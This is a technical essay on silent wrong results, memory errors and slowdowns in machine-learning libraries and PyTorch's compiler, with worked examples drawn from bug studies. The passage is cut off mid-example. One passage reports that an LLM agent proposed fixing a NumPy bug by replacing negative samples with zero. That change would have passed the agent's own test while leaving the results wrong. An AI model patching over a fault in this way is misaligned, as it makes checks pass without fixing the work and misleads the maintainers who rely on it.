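Data-loading workers pass batches to the main process through shared memory, a part of main memory that several processes can access. Docker, a container system, limits shared memory to 64 MB by default. A batch of 256 colour images of 224×224 pixels, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes 256 × 224 × 224 × 3 × 4 bytes, or about 154 MB. A worker that exceeds the limit typically crashes with a "bus error", although the machine may have plenty of free memory.

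GPUs have a small on-chip memory, called shared memory, that kernels can also run out of. In *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a kernel in FlashAttention, a library for the attention operation in language models. The kernel failed for vectors of length 8 and 16 but worked for length 32, because the code miscalculated how much on-chip memory it needed, which isn't always less for smaller inputs.

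On Linux, each tensor shared between processes can use up a file handle, and the limit is often 1,024 per process. A program that keeps many batches from its workers may stop with the error "Too many open files".

Disk space usually runs out because of checkpoints or logs. One bug in the study by Yu, Niu and colleagues made Colossal-AI waste disk space by saving a checkpoint after every pass through the data. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the weights and the optimizer's two moments take 84 GB in 32-bit precision, so 12 checkpoints fill a 1 TB disk.

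### Slowdowns

A program short of memory may slow down before it fails. When PyTorch's caching allocator returns unused segments to CUDA and retries the allocation, it has to wait for the GPU to finish its work. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) reports that this leaves the GPU idle for a while and sometimes causes significant slowdowns. PyTorch counts these retries in `memory_stats()`, and a count that keeps rising is a warning sign.

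Avoiding the error can also reduce speed. Huang and colleagues found that their preferred setup for a 14-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs ran out of memory with PyTorch's allocator. Two other setups fitted in memory but were 24.5% and 7.1% slower than the preferred setup with the researchers' own allocator. A user who switched to one of these would see no error and might never learn how much speed they had lost.

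Other slowdowns are unrelated to memory. Yu, Niu and colleagues mention a DeepSpeed bug that made the Adam optimizer more than four times slower on processors with AVX512, a set of instructions for fast arithmetic.

In Gao and colleagues' sample of 300 issues from seven GPU kernel libraries, 23 (7.7%) were about poor performance. One involved Triton, the language PyTorch's compiler uses for GPU code. A kernel ran in about 12 microseconds, but compiling it first took about 700 microseconds on every call. Measuring only the kernel's run time would have missed the problem. The calling code had declared some values as compile-time constants even though they changed between calls, so Triton compiled a new version each time. The slowdown disappeared when those values stayed the same.

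Code can run slowly even when the library is working as designed. When another user in the sample increased the length of the vectors in a model's attention layers by 3%, from 128 to 132, training throughput on H100 GPUs fell by 41%, from about 370 to 219 trillion operations per second. A FlashAttention maintainer explained that the library works best with certain lengths and may pad others to a multiple of 32, 64 or 128. Padding 132 to 192 adds 45% to the work, and padding it to 256 adds 94%.

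### Why users need a baseline

*From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026), a study of databases, defines a performance regression as a slowdown or loss of efficiency that a software change causes "relative to a relevant baseline". A slow program's output doesn't provide that baseline. The Keras user could compare TensorFlow 2 with TensorFlow 1, and the FlashAttention user knew how fast training had been at length 128. A newcomer who had used only the slow version would probably have assumed its speed was normal.

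Jiang and colleagues found that performance problems made up a larger share of bugs in LLM libraries than in general deep-learning frameworks. They suggest this is because LLM libraries contain complicated code for managing memory and generating text. But people who run LLMs also tend to track speed closely, for example in tokens per second, so they may notice and report more slowdowns.

A user without an older version to compare against can sometimes calculate a baseline. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, so PyTorch's example with n = 10,240 takes about 2.15 trillion. It ran in 0.11 seconds on an A100 GPU in full 32-bit mode. That is 19.5 trillion operations per second, about the maximum NVIDIA specifies for this GPU and mode. If the same product took half a second, the user would have good reason to investigate. This works well for large matrix products, but many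 other operators spend most of their time moving data, so the number of operations is a poor guide to how long they should take.

To measure a slowdown accurately, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. It should also exclude the first few calls, because PyTorch may spend up to a few seconds compiling a kernel the first time it runs. If times typically vary by 5% between runs, one run of each version can't reliably reveal a 3% slowdown. Averaging 100 independent runs of each reduces the uncertainty in the difference to about 5% × √(2/100) = 0.7%, which is small enough to detect a 3% slowdown.

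## Wrong results without an error message

A silent fault can be harder to notice than a slowdown, which the user can measure, because the program may run at normal speed, use a normal amount of memory and finish with a wrong answer. Most of the faults described here are in ordinary library code, so they can affect programs that never use a compiler such as `torch.compile`.

### Silent faults in Keras

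In 2021, Tambon and colleagues made the first study devoted to silent faults in TensorFlow. Its examples come from early releases of TensorFlow 2, so its percentages may not describe Keras today.

The researchers searched TensorFlow's tracker for closed issues with the labels "bug" and "keras" and found 1,168. Three reviewers independently checked each issue for a bug that was real, reproducible, silent and eventually fixed. All three accepted 57 issues. Two of the three accepted another 38, and the group kept 26 of those after discussion. Six of the resulting 83 were duplicates, user mistakes or unresolved problems, which left 77.

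That is 6.6% of the issues, but it isn't the share of Keras faults that are silent, because the reviewers also rejected issues for other reasons, such as a missing fix. They sorted the 77 bugs into seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 29.9% | Keras averaged losses incorrectly when batches had different sizes |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 20.8% | The Adam optimizer ignored a change in the learning rate |
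| Wrong displayed message | 15 | 19.5% | A progress bar flooded the screen with "=" characters |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | 13.0% | A model's accuracy fell after the user reloaded it |
| Wrong shape | 6 | 7.8% | Keras reported a layer's output shape as `(None, (2,))` instead of `(None, 2)` |
| Performance degradation | 4 | 5.2% | Repeated calls to `evaluate` used more and more memory |
| Wrong structure | 3 | 3.9% | Wrapping a model in another layer created duplicate layers |

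They also rated each bug's impact on a scale of four levels:

1. The bug affects only what appears on the screen.
2. It gives the user false information about the model, such as a wrong loss, but the model works as it should.
3. It changes how the model operates, for example its speed or a setting, with little effect on the output.
4. It changes the model's results.

Thirteen of the 23 wrong calculations reached level 4, as did six of the ten save-or-reload bugs. Most display bugs had low impact.

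The learning-rate bug is a level 3 example. A user stored a learning rate of 0.1 in a variable, ran one training step and then set the variable to 0. The model's single weight should then have stayed at 0.90, but it fell to 0.80, then 0.70, and ended at about 0.005. The first drops are close to 0.1 each, as if Keras had kept the old rate. The user ran the step through `tf.function`, which converts Python code into a TensorFlow graph, so this case is not purely eager. Setting the rate to 0 made the fault obvious. Someone who lowered it gradually, as most people do, would probably have seen only somewhat worse training.

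The largest group of bugs, 19 of the 77, was in Keras's internal engine, which users are not supposed to call directly. Tambon and colleagues could identify a precise fix for only 29 bugs. None of these came from mishandled corner cases, which caused about 15% of the TensorFlow bugs in Jia and colleagues' study. Tambon and colleagues suggest that corner cases tend to cause obvious symptoms. That may be true of Keras, but corner cases in numerical functions often produce wrong results silently, as later examples show.

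### A loss averaged over unequal batches

One of the wrong calculations involved three data points and a batch size of 2, so the first batch held two points and the second held one. Their mean losses were 10 and 9. Keras gave both batches the same weight:

(10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5

The correct mean counts the first batch twice:

(2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 29/3 ≈ 9.67

The fault affected the loss Keras reported for training and validation, but not the gradients. The model therefore trained correctly, and Tambon and colleagues rated the bug level 2.

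With a larger dataset, the error is much smaller. If 10,000 examples are split into batches of 32, there are 312 full batches and a last one of 16. The last batch should have a weight of 16/10,000, or 0.16%, but Keras would give it 1/313, or 0.32%. If its mean loss is 2 and the other batches average 1, Keras would report 1.0032 instead of 1.0016. Hardly anyone would notice this error, but it could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models.

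A user could detect this fault without knowing the true loss, because the loss of a fixed model on fixed data shouldn't depend on the batch size. In the small example, batch sizes of 1 and 3 both gave the correct loss of 9.67.

### A score that halved after reloading

The model that scored 100% before saving and 50% after reloading had only four data points, two in each of two classes. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to changed weights and put the bug at level 4. But the output they reproduce shows a cross-entropy loss of 0.0 both before and after reloading. This loss is close to zero only if the model gives every correct class a probability close to 1, and such a model classifies every point correctly. The weights therefore probably survived, and the mistake was probably in the accuracy calculation.

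One possible explanation for the accuracy of exactly 50% is that Keras switched accuracy functions after reloading. Keras has one function for labels that are class numbers, such as 0 or 1, and another for labels that are lists with a 1 in the position of the correct class. The second function takes the position of the largest entry as the class. Here each label had only one entry, so that function would have treated every label as class 0. It would have counted the two points in class 0 as right and the two in class 1 as wrong.

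If this is what happened, the predictions were fine and the bug belongs at level 2. The two cases look the same to users until they compare the model's predictions before and after reloading, which is a better test than comparing scores. A bug that changed the weights during saving or reloading would be much more serious, because people often save a model on one machine and use it on another without retesting it.

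### What users said about silent faults

To check whether these categories matter to users, Tambon and colleagues sent a survey to 4,187 email addresses, posted it on Reddit, and received 103 answers. Respondents rated each kind of bug from 1 to 5 on how hard it is to diagnose and how severe it is.

| Scenario | Had encountered it | Hard to diagnose (4 or 5) | Severe (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 45% | 54% | 55% |
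| Wrong parameter setting | 48% | 56% | 69% |
| Wrong displayed message | 34% | 36% | 21% |
| Wrong save or reload | 47% | 54% | 75% |
| Wrong shape | 51% | 20% | 45% |
| Performance degradation | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Wrong structure | 28% | 42% | 53% |

72.8% of respondents considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that cause an error or a hang. The true share could be lower, because the response rate was at most about 2.5% and people who have struggled with silent bugs may have been more likely to answer.

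The column on encounters has a different problem because it counts only bugs that people recognised. One respondent wrote about wrong parameter settings: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Slowdowns were the kind people encountered most often, but they made up only four of the 77 bugs in the tracker. The researchers think developers may prioritise bugs with a greater impact, and found that more serious kinds tended to get fixed sooner.

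### Integers that wrap around

Plausible but wrong numbers are an old problem in scientific computing. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on checking scientific Python code, cites experiments Hatton published in 1997, in which agreement between independent implementations of the same algorithm fell from six significant figures to one. Those programs predate NumPy, but today's numerical libraries can still produce such errors.

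Integer overflow is one of the simplest causes of silent wrong results. An unsigned 8-bit integer holds values from 0 to 255. A larger value wraps around, leaving the remainder after division by 256, so 257 becomes 1.

*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent wrong result in CuPy, which offers NumPy's and SciPy's functions on GPUs. A user called `convolve2d` on two one-element arrays, one holding 257 as a 64-bit integer and the other holding 1 as an 8-bit integer. The correct result is their product, 257. SciPy did the arithmetic in 64 bits and returned this value, but CuPy used 8 bits and returned 1.

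CuPy still labelled this result as a 64-bit integer, and it had the right shape, so a test that checked only type and shape would have passed. Jiang and colleagues found that many tests in LLM libraries check indirect signs like these instead of the values.

Another example comes from cuDF, a GPU library for tables that resembles pandas. A user converted the decimal number −72462.12 to a 32-bit integer and got 13437. Rathnasuriya and colleagues call this an inaccurate default value, but it is exactly what wraparound would give:

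1. With five digits after the decimal point, cuDF stores −72462.12 as the whole number −7,246,212,000.
2. A 32-bit integer can hold only 4,294,967,296 different values. Adding this number twice brings the stored value into range, at 1,343,722,592.
3. Dividing by 100,000 to restore the decimal point gives 13437.2, which becomes 13437.

Converting −48938 in the other direction gave −5988.32704, which also matches. The code seems to have reduced the number to 32 bits at the wrong point. The result has the wrong sign here, but other inputs would give a positive number of a believable size.

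pandas has had conversion faults too. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) includes an old one, in which pandas improperly turned dates with a time zone into floating-point numbers. Even a correct conversion of this kind can lose information. pandas has traditionally stored dates as nanoseconds since 1970, a number that is now around 1.8 × 10¹⁸. At that size, 64-bit floating-point numbers lie 256 apart, so converting a date and back can shift it by up to 128 nanoseconds.

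### Subtracting nearly equal numbers

When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits cancel and the result may consist mostly of rounding error. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation.

It caused a fault in NumPy's `random.wald`, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. This distribution describes, for example, how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a threshold. The function sometimes returned negative numbers when the mean was very large, although such a time can't be negative.

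For mean m and scale s, NumPy followed a standard method. It draws a number N from the normal distribution, sets Y = mN² and calculates a candidate

X = m + (m / 2s) × (Y − √(Y² + 4sY)).

When m = 100,000,000, s = 1 and N = 2, Y is 400,000,000. The exact square root is 400,000,001.999999995, which gives X = 0.25. But 64-bit floating-point numbers of this size are about 0.00000006 apart, so the computer rounds the root to 400,000,002. The bracket becomes exactly −2, and X becomes 0. For some other values of N, rounding makes the root one step too large, and multiplying the extra 0.00000006 by 50 million gives an X of about −3.

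An LLM agent found this fault. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages and write property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. For this fault, the rule was that every sample must be at least zero.

The agent also proposed fixing the bug by replacing negative samples with zero or drawing them again. Replacing them with zero would have passed the agent's own test, but a sample that should have been 0.25 would still have come out as 0. The researchers instead rewrote the unstable calculation, and NumPy merged their version. According to their follow-up article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, the new calculation reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

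Most of the agent's 984 reports are less certain. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They drew the 50 from the top-scoring 80% of reports, so the share among all 984 may be lower. Of the 21 reports with the highest score, 18 were valid. The follow-up article also mentions potential bugs in SciPy and pandas. Hypothesis, the project whose testing library the agent used, confirms that some of the pandas bugs were real. Tests of this kind were finding real bugs before LLMs wrote them. *Falsify your Software* describes some in NumPy and the astronomy library Astropy.

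Rewriting the formula doesn't always solve a precision problem. *OFP-Repair* (2025), a paper on repairing such errors, describes a SciPy issue in which developers first changed the order of the calculation, then decided they needed numbers with more digits. It also mentions a NumPy issue that developers closed without a fix. The paper draws on a study by Franco and colleagues, who collected 269 numerical bugs from NumPy, SciPy and three other numerical libraries.

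### Edge cases in mathematical functions

Some functions give correct results for ordinary inputs and wrong ones near the limits of the number format. SciPy's `special.i0` computes a Bessel function that statisticians use in a distribution for angles. For large x, the function is approximately

I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx).

At x = 713, the correct value is about 6.71 × 10³⁰⁷, which is below the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. SciPy returned infinity because it calculated e⁷¹³ before dividing by √(2π × 713), or about 67. The value of e⁷¹³ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰⁹, which is too large for a 64-bit number and becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by 67 still gives infinity.

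In *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) found this fault using VistaFuzz, a tool that uses an LLM to turn documentation into rules for valid inputs. They also found it in NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore. The developers of SciPy, NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow have confirmed it. Several of these libraries probably adapted the same older code. A user who checked SciPy's answer against PyTorch's would have found that both gave infinity.

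Two other faults from the same study were in TensorFlow. Its `hypot` function calculates the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, √(a² + b²). When both shorter sides were 10²⁰⁰, it returned infinity because their squares overflowed, although the correct length is about 1.41 × 10²⁰⁰. Its `erf` function, which is closely related to the normal distribution, returned NaN for 10²⁰⁰ instead of 1.

Few users need extreme inputs like these, but programs can produce them by accident, for instance when training becomes unstable. The fault in the library then makes the original problem harder to find.

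Duan and colleagues tested 7,718 functions in 12 libraries and reported 74 issues. Developers have confirmed 47 as bugs and fixed 38 of these. Sixty-three of the reports were about wrong NaN or infinite values (including a few finite results where NaN was correct), and the other 11 were about crashes. NumPy, SciPy and scikit-learn had only five reports between them, and the one in scikit-learn was a crash. The tool can't recognise an ordinary number that is wrong, so these low counts don't show that the three libraries rarely give wrong answers. It would have missed both the CuPy and the cuDF faults.

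### Faults and surprising behaviour

A surprising result is a fault only if it contradicts what the library is supposed to do, and the user may have to read the documentation to find out. For example, the standard deviation of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 1.118 in NumPy and 1.291 in pandas. By default, NumPy divides the sum of squared deviations by 4 and pandas divides it by 3. Statisticians use both formulas, and both libraries document their choice.

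Wraparound can also be documented behaviour. If a user adds 100 to a NumPy array of unsigned 8-bit integers that contains 200, the result is 44, because the user chose a type that can't hold 300. The CuPy case was different because one of the inputs had 64 bits and SciPy's version kept all 64. Until version 2.0, NumPy's default integer had 32 bits on Windows and 64 bits on most other systems. Squaring 50,000 in an array could therefore give 2,500,000,000 on Linux and −1,794,967,296 on Windows, although neither result came from a software fault.

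Sometimes two libraries return different results and neither is mathematically wrong. Rathnasuriya and colleagues describe a CuPy function, `map_coordinates`, that looks up values at positions between the points of a grid. For a position of exactly 0.5, CuPy and SciPy rounded differently and returned different values. Points 0 and 1 are equally close, so either choice is defensible on its own. The difference counts as a bug because people use CuPy's function as a replacement for SciPy's.

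LLM agents find this distinction difficult too. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a function in python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter. It assumed that Easter must fall on a Sunday, but one of the function's options returned Friday, 19 April for the year 2480. That option uses the Julian calendar, while Python works out weekdays from the Gregorian one. The maintainers said the behaviour was intended but acknowledged it was confusing. In another report, the agent assumed that the `LookupDict` class in the requests library should work like a Python dictionary, although its maintainer had already said it was not meant to.

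User mistakes can also look like silent faults. UvA DL Notebooks' *Guide 3*, from a deep-learning course, warns about multiplying matrices along the wrong dimension. PyTorch normally raises an error because the sizes don't match. But if the batch size equals the number of input features, say 64, the sizes match and the program continues with meaningless numbers. Running it with a batch size of 63 would reveal the mistake.

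### NaN and infinity

NaN and infinity show that something unusual has happened if someone prints the result, but they usually don't stop the program. When a program divides zero by zero on a CPU, PyTorch prints nothing, while NumPy prints a warning that Python normally shows only once for each line of code. Rathnasuriya and colleagues explain that GPUs, unlike CPUs, don't set a flag when a calculation overflows or produces NaN, so developers have to add their own checks.

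In one of the bugs in their collection, a PyTorch user calculated the 3-norm of a tensor, which is the cube root of the sum of its cubed absolute values. The tensor held a single 16-bit number, 0.0001. The norm of one positive number is the number itself, so the gradient should be 1, but PyTorch returned NaN. The likely reason is that the smallest positive 16-bit floating-point number is about 0.00000006, so the square of 0.0001 rounds to zero. Dividing by this zero gives infinity, and multiplying infinity by another zero gives NaN.

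NaN tends to spread, which makes it easier to notice. Any sum or mean that includes a NaN is also NaN. If the loss becomes NaN, the gradients usually do too, and so do the weights after the next update. By then, the value that caused the problem may be thousands of operations back.

But NaN can also disappear. pandas uses it to mark missing data and skips it by default, so the mean of 1, NaN and 5 is 3. If the NaN came from a fault, the user gets an ordinary number calculated from too few values. In plain Python, `max(1, nan)` returns 1 and `max(nan, 1)` returns NaN, because every comparison with NaN is false and Python then keeps the first value. Duan and colleagues mention an earlier finding that PyTorch's `matrix_exp` could drop a NaN on a GPU, but only if the input came directly from a logarithm.

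Infinity disappears even more easily, because dividing an ordinary number by infinity gives zero. Suppose a program uses the faulty `hypot` to scale the vector (10²⁰⁰, 10²⁰⁰) to length 1. Both components should become about 0.71, but the computed length is infinite, so both become 0. The program then continues with a vector that looks normal but has no direction.

The share of wrong results that contain NaN depends on how researchers look for them. Rathnasuriya and colleagues collected 397 numerical bugs in GPU programs from GitHub, and 179 of them (45.1%) gave wrong results. Only 43 of those 179 (24%) involved NaN outputs. A few more may have involved infinite values, but most of the reported wrong results were probably ordinary numbers. Duan and colleagues found a much higher share of NaNs because of what their tool can detect.

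It may also be unclear whether a NaN is a fault. In the thread *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)* on Apple's developer forum, a user reports that a softmax gives NaN on a newer Apple chip but not on an older one. Softmax turns a row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Language models hide certain tokens by giving them a very low score, such as −1,000,000,000. If a program hides every token in a row, all the scores are equal and softmax gives them equal weights. But one common 16-bit format can't hold anything below −65,504, so the scores become minus infinity. Softmax first subtracts the largest score from each one, and minus infinity minus itself is NaN.

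This may not fully explain the user's case, because the thread's title mentions bf16, a 16-bit format that can hold −1,000,000,000. A participant searched Apple's documentation but didn't find what softmax should return in such cases, so it's hard to say whether the new chip's behaviour is a fault or merely different.

Running the same code on the CPU can help narrow down the cause. In another Apple thread, *CoreML GPU NaN bug with fused QKV attention on macOS Tahoe*, a user found that a model's attention layers returned NaN on the GPU but worked on the CPU. The NaNs stopped when the user turned off an optimisation that merges two operations.

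### Weights that never changed on an Apple GPU

Some device-specific faults produce no NaN. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes training a small autoencoder on a MacBook. An autoencoder has an encoder that converts the input into an internal representation and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that representation. The loss stopped falling much too early. Simon assumed the settings were wrong and spent days changing them and rewriting the loss function.

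Eventually Simon compared the weights before and after a few training steps. The decoder's weights had changed, but the encoder's were exactly the same. The encoder's gradients were not zero, and the simpler optimizer SGD updated its weights correctly, but Adam did not.

Call Adam's two running averages m and v, for a weight w with gradient g. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps, each update has three steps:

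1. m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
2. v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
3. w ← w − learning rate × m / (√v + 0.00000001)

Simon found that the encoder's largest m was 196,000 but that v was zero everywhere. This should be impossible with nonzero gradients, so step 2 must have failed. That failure alone would have been easy to see, because with a learning rate of 0.001 and v = 0, step 3 would have changed a weight by about 0.001 × 196,000 / 0.00000001, or roughly 20 billion. But step 3 also failed, so the weights didn't change, which hid the failure of step 2.

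Both steps used operators that could not write correctly to "non-contiguous" tensors on Apple GPUs. PyTorch normally stores a matrix row by row. When a program transposes the matrix, PyTorch usually leaves the numbers where they are and reads them in a different order, which makes the tensor non-contiguous. Simon had initialised the encoder's weights as the transpose of the decoder's, and Adam's averages had the same layout. The operators `addcmul_` (step 2) and `addcdiv_` (step 3) computed the right values but wrote them to a temporary block of memory and never copied them back to the original tensor. The decoder's weights had the normal layout, so they trained as usual.

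The loss still fell at first because the decoder could learn something from a fixed encoder. Simon became suspicious only because the same kind of model had reached much lower losses in earlier runs. Someone training it for the first time might have concluded that the design didn't work.

PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operators. On older versions, storing the weights in the normal layout avoids the problem. According to Simon, functions that fill a tensor with random numbers, such as `normal_` and `uniform_`, still had the same fault in PyTorch 2.10 on macOS versions before 15. A transposed tensor passed to one of these functions may therefore keep its old values without PyTorch reporting an error.

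## Wrong results introduced by compilers

A user can turn on `torch.compile` with one line of code, and the compiled program should give the same results as before, apart from rounding. Users can check those results against the same program run in eager mode, whereas they rarely have a reference answer for other silent faults. But running both versions every time would cancel the gain in speed, and a few early comparisons can miss a fault that affects only some inputs.

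### How often PyTorch's compiler gives wrong results

Li and colleagues searched PyTorch's tracker for closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned `torch.compile`, and found 2,542. They removed 581 requests for features or help, 379 issues that weren't about compiler bugs, and 1,329 with other symptoms, such as crashes, leaving 253 reports of wrong output. They then removed 93 reports that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 with no clear cause, so the final sample has 116 bugs.

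| Type | Bugs | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph: capture | 18 | 15.5% | The graph doesn't match the user's program |
| Graph: caching | 5 | 4.3% | PyTorch reuses a graph that no longer applies |
| Operator: transformation | 21 | 18.1% | The compiler breaks down or combines operators incorrectly |
| Operator: code generation | 23 | 19.8% | The C++ or GPU code computes something different |
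| Memory: in-place changes | 25 | 21.6% | A change to one tensor doesn't reach others that share its memory, or reaches the wrong ones |
| Memory: layout | 14 | 12.1% | The code reads a tensor's numbers in the wrong order |
| Other | 10 | 8.6% | Wrong precision, wrong compiler settings or a fault in another library |

Operator-related bugs therefore make up 37.9% of the sample, memory-related bugs 33.6% and graph-related bugs 19.8%.

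The researchers also counted the issues that PyTorch's developers had labelled high priority in the year to April 2025. Of 296 such issues, 138 were about `torch.compile`. Of those 138, 57 (41.3%) were wrong outputs and 58 were crashes. An earlier study of other deep-learning compilers had found wrong outputs in 26.3% of bugs. Li and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the problem is particularly serious in `torch.compile`.

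Their own larger sample suggests a different explanation. Before filtering by symptom, they had 1,582 issues about compiler bugs, of which only 253 (16%) reported wrong output. The two samples cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from the special attention developers give to silent faults. When PyTorch (2025) listed the critical fixes it would accept for the 2.7.1 patch release, it put silent correctness problems first, ahead of crashes and deadlocks.

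### Capturing the program as a graph

TorchDynamo, the stage that captures the graph, can easily miss code that affects the result without being a tensor operation.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user switches on a mode that replaces every addition with a multiplication, then runs a compiled function that returns `x + x`. For x = 3, the answer should be 3 × 3 = 9, but the compiled function ignores the mode and returns 6.

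Nine of the 18 capture bugs came from incomplete analysis of custom code, such as a user's own gradient function. In another five, the compiler removed or altered something the program needed. For example, `torch.manual_seed` sets the seed for random numbers but produces no tensor, so the compiler deleted the call as dead code. The program still ran, but it generated random numbers without using the user's seed.

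The last four involved functions that later stages of the compiler didn't support. PyTorch can handle such functions safely with a graph break, where it ends the graph, runs the unsupported function in ordinary Python and then starts a new graph. In these four cases it left the function out instead.

Some differences at this stage are documented behaviour rather than faults. In eager mode, a program can change how gradients are computed by wrapping the call to `backward()` in a context manager, a Python construct that applies a setting to a block of code. PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025) explains that the compiler fixes the details of the backward pass when it compiles the forward pass. A setting applied only around `backward()` may therefore have no effect, which produces the same symptom as a capture bug.

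### Guards and stale graphs

Guards are the conditions that PyTorch stores with a finished graph and checks before reusing it. If a guard fails, PyTorch looks for another stored graph that fits, and recompiles the function if it finds none.

PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting* shows the guards for a function that adds 1 to a 3×3 tensor. They require the next input to be a tensor of 32-bit numbers, to have the same size and row-by-row layout, and not to need gradients. Other guards cover global settings.

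A guard that is too strict wastes time on recompilation but doesn't cause wrong results. A log in the forum thread *Compiling the optimizer with PT2* shows PyTorch recompiling the AdamW optimizer because the learning rate had changed, though the old and new values first differ in the twelfth significant digit. The compiler had treated the rate as a constant, so without the guard the optimizer would have kept using the old rate, as in the Keras fault described earlier.

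The opposite mistake, a guard that is too loose or missing, gives wrong answers. Li and colleagues describe a model that stores a counter and the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each call raises the counter by one and returns the number at that position, so six calls should return all six numbers in order. The compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The guards failed to track the counter, so PyTorch reused an outdated graph on the last two calls.

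The first four answers were correct, so a test that compared only the first call with eager mode would have passed. Real models can contain similar counters, for example to track the current position while generating text.

A missing guard can also stop a model from learning. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, describe PyTorch issue 115607, in which the model failed to update if the program ran a forward pass without a backward pass in one of its training steps. A plausible explanation involves the optimizer, which skips any weight that has no gradient:

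1. The program runs a step without a backward pass, so no weight has a gradient.
2. PyTorch compiles the optimizer's update during this step, and the resulting graph changes no weights.
3. Later steps do compute gradients, but no guard checks for them.
4. PyTorch keeps reusing the empty graph, and the weights stay the same.

A user would probably notice eventually, because the whole model stops changing. But Jiang, Zhou and colleagues point out that if the program doesn't record the loss at every step, the developer can't tell when the updates stopped. The forward-only step that caused the problem could be thousands of steps earlier.

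### Rewriting operators

PyTorch has so many operators that writing separate low-level code for each would be a lot of work. The compiler therefore breaks many of them into simpler ones, then looks for ways to combine or simplify the result.

In 13 of the 21 transformation bugs, the simpler operators did not behave exactly like the original. Unusual settings often triggered the difference. For example, the compiler mishandled `diag_embed`, which places numbers on the diagonal of a matrix, when the user gave a negative dimension number. Eager mode handled the same call correctly because it used different code.

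Compilers can also introduce errors when they simplify a calculation. If part of the calculation never changes, the compiler can work it out once in advance, which is called constant folding. Li and colleagues found a fault in this step with their own testing tool. The program added two tensors of ones, both stored as complex numbers. Each entry should have been 1 + 1 = 2, but the compiled program returned 2 + i, as if the constant had been 1 + i. The developers have since fixed the fault. The compiler's handling of complex numbers is still relatively new, and PyTorch describes its support for them in version 2.14 as experimental.

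### Tensors that share memory

If `y` is a view of part of `x`, the two share memory, so changing `y` in place must also change `x`. When the compiler rewrites an in-place change, it therefore has to copy the new values to every place where the program will read them.

Mistakes in this process caused 25 of the 116 bugs, more than any other single kind. In 17 of them, the compiler lost track of which tensors shared memory. One case involved `unfold`, which divides a tensor into windows without copying it. Suppose `x` holds −1, 2, −3 and 4, and the program runs:

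```python
y = x.unfold(0, 2, 2)    # two windows: (-1, 2) and (-3, 4)
y.abs_()                 # remove the minus signs in place
total = x.sum()
```

In eager mode, `x` becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and the total is 10. With the fault, the change reached `y` but not `x`, so `x` would keep its minus signs and the total would be 2. Printing `y` wouldn't reveal the problem.

The compiler can also make the reverse mistake, in which a change reaches a tensor that it shouldn't. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a program doubles `x`, joins it to `y` to form `c`, swaps the first two columns of `c`, and adds `x` to them. Joining tensors copies the data, so the swap should leave `x` alone. For the first row, the doubled `x` is (0, 2):

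- Correct: (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2).
- Compiled: (4, 0).

The compiled answer is the result of adding (2, 0) to itself, so the swap seems to have changed `x` as well. The second row fits the same explanation. The compiler may have stored `x` directly inside `c` to avoid copying it.

The other 14 memory bugs involve layout, the order in which a tensor's numbers lie in memory. One affected a program that replaces each value in a list with its position in a second list. With the second list (10, 20, 30), the input (20, 30, 10) should become (1, 2, 0). The program first finds all matching pairs of positions:

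| Position in second list | Position in input |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |

PyTorch stores this table column by column, as 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, so the right-hand column starts at the fourth number. The compiled code assumed the usual row-by-row layout and started at the second, so it read 1, 2, 2 instead of 2, 0, 1. All three numbers are valid positions, so no bounds check would fail. The program would write its results to the wrong places and return something like (0, 0, 2).

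This is a common way to turn labels into class numbers before training. A model trained on the wrong labels would perform badly, and its developer might spend a long time looking for a problem in the model itself.

### Generating low-level code

Li and colleagues found 23 bugs in the C++ and Triton code that TorchInductor generates. A single operator could trigger each bug, usually with extreme values or an unusual setting. Thirteen came from inaccurate formulas or wrong precision, seven from missing special cases and three from misuse of the low-level language.

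Compiled code can also give wrong results when it omits a special case, as happened with PyTorch's `polygamma` operator, which computes a family of functions numbered by n. PyTorch has a separate, more accurate routine for n = 1, but the generated C++ used the general formula, which made the errors larger. Such a fault is harder to identify than a wrong index because the result is still roughly right.

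A small loss of precision can grow in the next operation. In one bug, the compiler incorrectly converted an intermediate result to a 16-bit number in a program that also used the tangent function. Near 1.57, these numbers lie about 0.001 apart, so 1.57 becomes 1.5703125. The change is only about 0.02%, but tangents rise steeply here:

- tan(1.57) ≈ 1,256.
- tan(1.5703125) ≈ 2,067.

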